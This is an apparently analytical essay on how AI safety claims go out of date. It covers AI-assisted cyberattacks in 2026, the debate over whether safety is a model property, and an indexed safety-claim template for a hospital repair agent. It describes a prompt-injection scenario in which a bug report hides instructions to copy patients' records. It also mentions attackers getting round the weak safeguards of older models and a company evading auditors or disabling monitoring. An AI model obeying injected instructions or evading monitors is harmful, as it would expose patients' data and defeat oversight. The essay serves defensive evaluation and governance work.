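Recent events in cybersecurity show how quickly a claim about the world can go out of date. On 22 September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

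The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", harnesses that security testers had built for authorised attacks on their own clients. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) names Artex as the main one. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. According to the NCSC, attackers combine these frameworks with cheap open models or with commercial models they access through illegal resellers.

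Attackers don't need new models. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the security firm CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Many use older models whose safeguards are easy to get round. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to a database. An evaluator who had tested the same kind of model as a chatbot, without a harness, could have concluded that it was unable to do this.

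The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave the typical attacker "no new capability". Yet it also described "an uplift in capability", because the agents work faster, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. The two statements are consistent if the first is about the kinds of attack and the second about their number. Suppose a skilled person charges $400 per attempt and succeeds 2% of the time, while an agent costs $4 per attempt and succeeds 1% of the time. An attacker who spends $10,000 can expect an average of 0.5 successes from hiring people and 25 from running agents. The claim that the model "enables no new kind of attack" would still be true, so a safety claim should also cover the cost and number of attacks.

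The reports are weaker evidence about how much attacks have risen. The NCSC's published remarks don't quantify the rise. These attacks are also noisy, so defenders may be detecting a larger share of them than of attacks by people. Nor do the reports separate the effect of better harnesses from that of cheaper or stronger models.

For well-defended organisations, much less has changed. The NCSC judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A claim that an open model poses little threat could therefore have lapsed for a clinic with old, unpatched software and still hold for a bank. The change was also foreseeable, because the NCSC had earlier forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. Anyone writing a safety claim after that forecast could have specified that the claim would lapse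 if such attacks increased.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

The NCSC advises defenders on what to do, whatever model the attacker has. Safety engineers have traditionally thought in a similar way. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that these engineers assess a system in the setting where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on certain roads and in certain weather. Researchers working on the most advanced AI models usually look beyond any one application, for example at whether a model can explain how to make a bomb.

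Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, apart from a few exceptions, safety questions about a model are meaningless without a specified context. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email, and the harm comes from the page or attachment it leads to, which the model has no access to. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about biology in general. The exceptions include child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used.

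"AI Safety Is Not a Model Property" concludes that most defences against misuse should be outside the model, where attacks arrive. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, for example, work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. The essay also recommends judging a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools.

The case for judging the model itself is most convincing when a developer is deciding whether to publish the weights. Once published, the model can be used in any setting, including ones that don't exist yet. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that some new tool or change in the world makes the model seriously dangerous. Over ten years, the chance is nearly 10%. A developer that hosts the model can limit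 how long the danger lasts by retesting the model every year and switching it off if necessary. A developer that publishes the weights can't, so it needs evidence beforehand about what the model could do in a wide range of settings, with further training and better harnesses.

Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case allows for future improvements with two buffers, one for a year's expected progress in harnesses and prompts, and one for extra training with a stated amount of compute. Once progress has used up these buffers, the developer must write a new safety case. Suppose the limit on a dangerous task is 50%, the model scores 20%, and the developer expects a year of better harnesses to add 15 points. The expected score after a year is 35%, which is within the limit. If someone publishes a harness after four months that adds 35 points, the score rises to 55% and the claim lapses eight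 months early. The developer can then restrict the model if it hosts it, but can only warn people if it has published the weights.

Cullen (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or deployment. That seems right, and it also applies to measurement. How much harm a model does depends on its context, but a developer sometimes has to decide before it knows the context, and then a bounded estimate of generic capability is the best evidence it can get. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend testing what attackers could do with the best models, to give defenders early warning. This is a test of generic capability too, though they would use the result to improve defences rather than to certify the model.

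Events since 2024 support parts of both positions. Narayanan and Kapoor cited work they had contributed to, which found that open models added little risk in automated discovery of software flaws. That may well have been correct for the models and harnesses of the time. In November 2026, however, the NCSC said cheap open models were part of the reason attacks had become faster and cheaper, and nobody can withdraw those models. The NCSC also found that ordinary good security would prevent nearly all the attacks, which strongly supports putting defences outside the model.

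### A template for an indexed claim

Tarnbrook has a narrower question because it controls the setting. Its main worry is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. For example, an attacker could file a bug report with hidden instructions for the repair agent to copy patients' records. The table sets out an indexed claim that this attack won't work.

| Item | What to state | Tarnbrook's repair agent |
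|---|---|---|
| Claim | The harm, and who might cause it | Nobody can obtain patients' records by filing a bug report that the agent reads |
| Model | Exact version and any further training | Model M, version of 3 November 2026, no further training |
| Tools | Harness, tools and permissions | mini-SWE-agent 2.4.6, a command line in a sealed container, no web access, no database login |
| Budget | Time, tokens and attempts | 50 minutes and 10 million tokens per bug, one attempt |
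| Elicitation | Who searched for failures, how and when | Two outside testers, ten days in November 2026, 300 reports with hidden instructions, dummy records on a nearby server |
| Result | Successes, attempts and uncertainty | 0 of 300 (95% confidence interval 0% to 1.2%) |
| Defenders | People and systems that would stop or notice the harm | An engineer reviews every patch, and an alarm reports any attempt to connect outside the container |
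| Baseline | What the risk is compared with | Engineers reading the reports themselves, with no known leak in two years |
| Lapse conditions | Changes that end the claim, and a final date | Any new tool or login, a new model or harness version, notes kept between bugs, a published attack on the harness, more than a tenth of patches approved in under two minutes, or 31 May 2027 |

The safety claim rests mainly on the agent having no login and no connection to the outside. The test result alone wouldn't be enough, because if attackers filed 100 malicious reports a year, a success rate of 1.2% would allow about one leak a year, which Tarnbrook couldn't accept. The tests check for routes that the engineers overlooked.

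A lapse condition has to be something a person can observe. "A significant change in the threat environment" is too vague, because two managers could disagree for months about whether it had happened. How quickly engineers approve patches is easy to record, and it would show if careful review had become a formality. The final date covers changes nobody thought to list.

Some changes should end the claim at once, while others only require another test. Giving the agent a database login would remove the main reason for thinking the records are safe, so Tarnbrook should withdraw the claim before making the change. After a small harness update, Tarnbrook could pause the agent for an afternoon and rerun the 300 reports. The testers should also write new reports, because a supplier may have fixed the published attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

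The claim doesn't cover what an attacker could do with the underlying model. Tarnbrook would have to rely on tests by the developer or a government institute for that.

### Rules on testing again

OpenAI wrote its framework partly to meet the EU's Code of Practice, so the framework is an example of how one company applies the Code. When OpenAI accepts the remaining risk of a model, it records its reasons and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which those reasons may no longer hold. This record is close to the last row of the template, although OpenAI doesn't specifically promise in the framework to publish the conditions.

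For models that the EU AI Act covers, OpenAI will update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined those reasons. Its examples are further training that changes the model's abilities, new uses or connections that increase the risk, and a serious incident. It will also check every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code.

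The six-month check would miss some of the changes described above. A model with unchanged abilities can become more dangerous because its targets have weaker defences. An older model may also drop out of the check once it is no longer among OpenAI's most capable, even though many attackers CrowdStrike tracks use older models from other developers. The general duty to respond to reasonable grounds would cover both cases, but only if someone at the company learns of the change.

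Other companies' policies contain lapse conditions without using the term. One reason Google might accept a risk is that other public models are just as capable and poorly protected. That reason no longer applies if their developers add strong safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for AI research also covers expected progress, so a claim to be below it can lapse before anything has visibly changed.

Some proposals go further and call for claims to be updated continuously. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that each finding state the conditions under which it is valid and lapse automatically when a key assumption fails.

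| | OpenAI | Buhl and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular checks | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | At regular intervals, after events, or both | Thorough periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance |
| Events that prompt a review | Material change in abilities or use, serious incident | New jailbreak, significant improvement after release | New release, serious incident |
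| Monitoring between reviews | Monitoring after release, lighter tests at trigger points | Measurements that bear on the claims, such as how often refusals work | Automatic checks for changes in a model's behaviour or configuration |
| If a key condition fails | New risk assessment, then an updated report | Updated safety case | The finding lapses automatically |

The most important difference, shown in the last row, is when the old finding stops applying. OpenAI's rules let the old report stand until the company has finished a new assessment, while Brundage and colleagues propose that the finding lapse before then. Their approach fits the principle that a system counts as unsafe until someone has shown otherwise.

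However, a claim that lapses automatically can lapse because of a false alarm. If a company monitors ten conditions, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month, it will have at least one false alarm in about 40% of months. A company that had to shut down its product each time would soon write vaguer conditions. It would be better to withdraw the claim and restrict the product to a setting for which the evidence still holds. For instance, Tarnbrook could keep running the agent on bug reports written by its own staff while retesting it on reports from outside.

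### How a lapse shows and who would notice

Harm is a late and unreliable sign that a claim has lapsed. Suppose a new trick raises the success rate of malicious reports at Tarnbrook from almost zero to 5%, and attackers file 20 such reports a month. The first month would still have a 36% chance of passing without a leak. If Tarnbrook added the trick to its 300 test reports and ran them again, it would expect about 15 successes. But it would have to know about the trick first, so someone at the company needs to be responsible for following security research and passing new attacks to the testers.

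Tarnbrook and the model's developer see different changes. Tarnbrook's engineers know when they give the agent a new tool, but they may not know that doing so ends a safety claim. The simplest remedy is to put the lapse conditions in the system that grants permissions, so that nobody can add a login without seeing them. The developer sees how customers use its hosted model. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier to detect misuse afterwards, from hundreds of requests by the same account, than to build safety into the model. Illegal resellers make such misuse harder to detect if they mix many customers' requests in one account.

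When people run open weights on their own machines, the developer can't see how they use the model, so the first to notice that a safety claim has lapsed are likely to be victims, security firms and agencies such as the NCSC. The firms and agencies see attacks on many organisations but may not be able to tell which model an attacker used. Developers could ask them to report evidence relevant to a published claim, such as a known model being used in a new kind of attack.

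A company that has broken one of its own conditions could hide this from outside auditors, who depend on what it shows them. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and auditors rely more on the company's information at the lower levels. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Automatic monitoring would help reveal breaches, provided the company can't switch it off unnoticed.

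The signs can also become unreliable. AI-assisted attacks are easy to detect now because the agents try so many things so quickly. The NCSC warns that this may change if future frameworks are built for stealth. A defender who counts alarms could then record fewer attacks even as the actual number rises.
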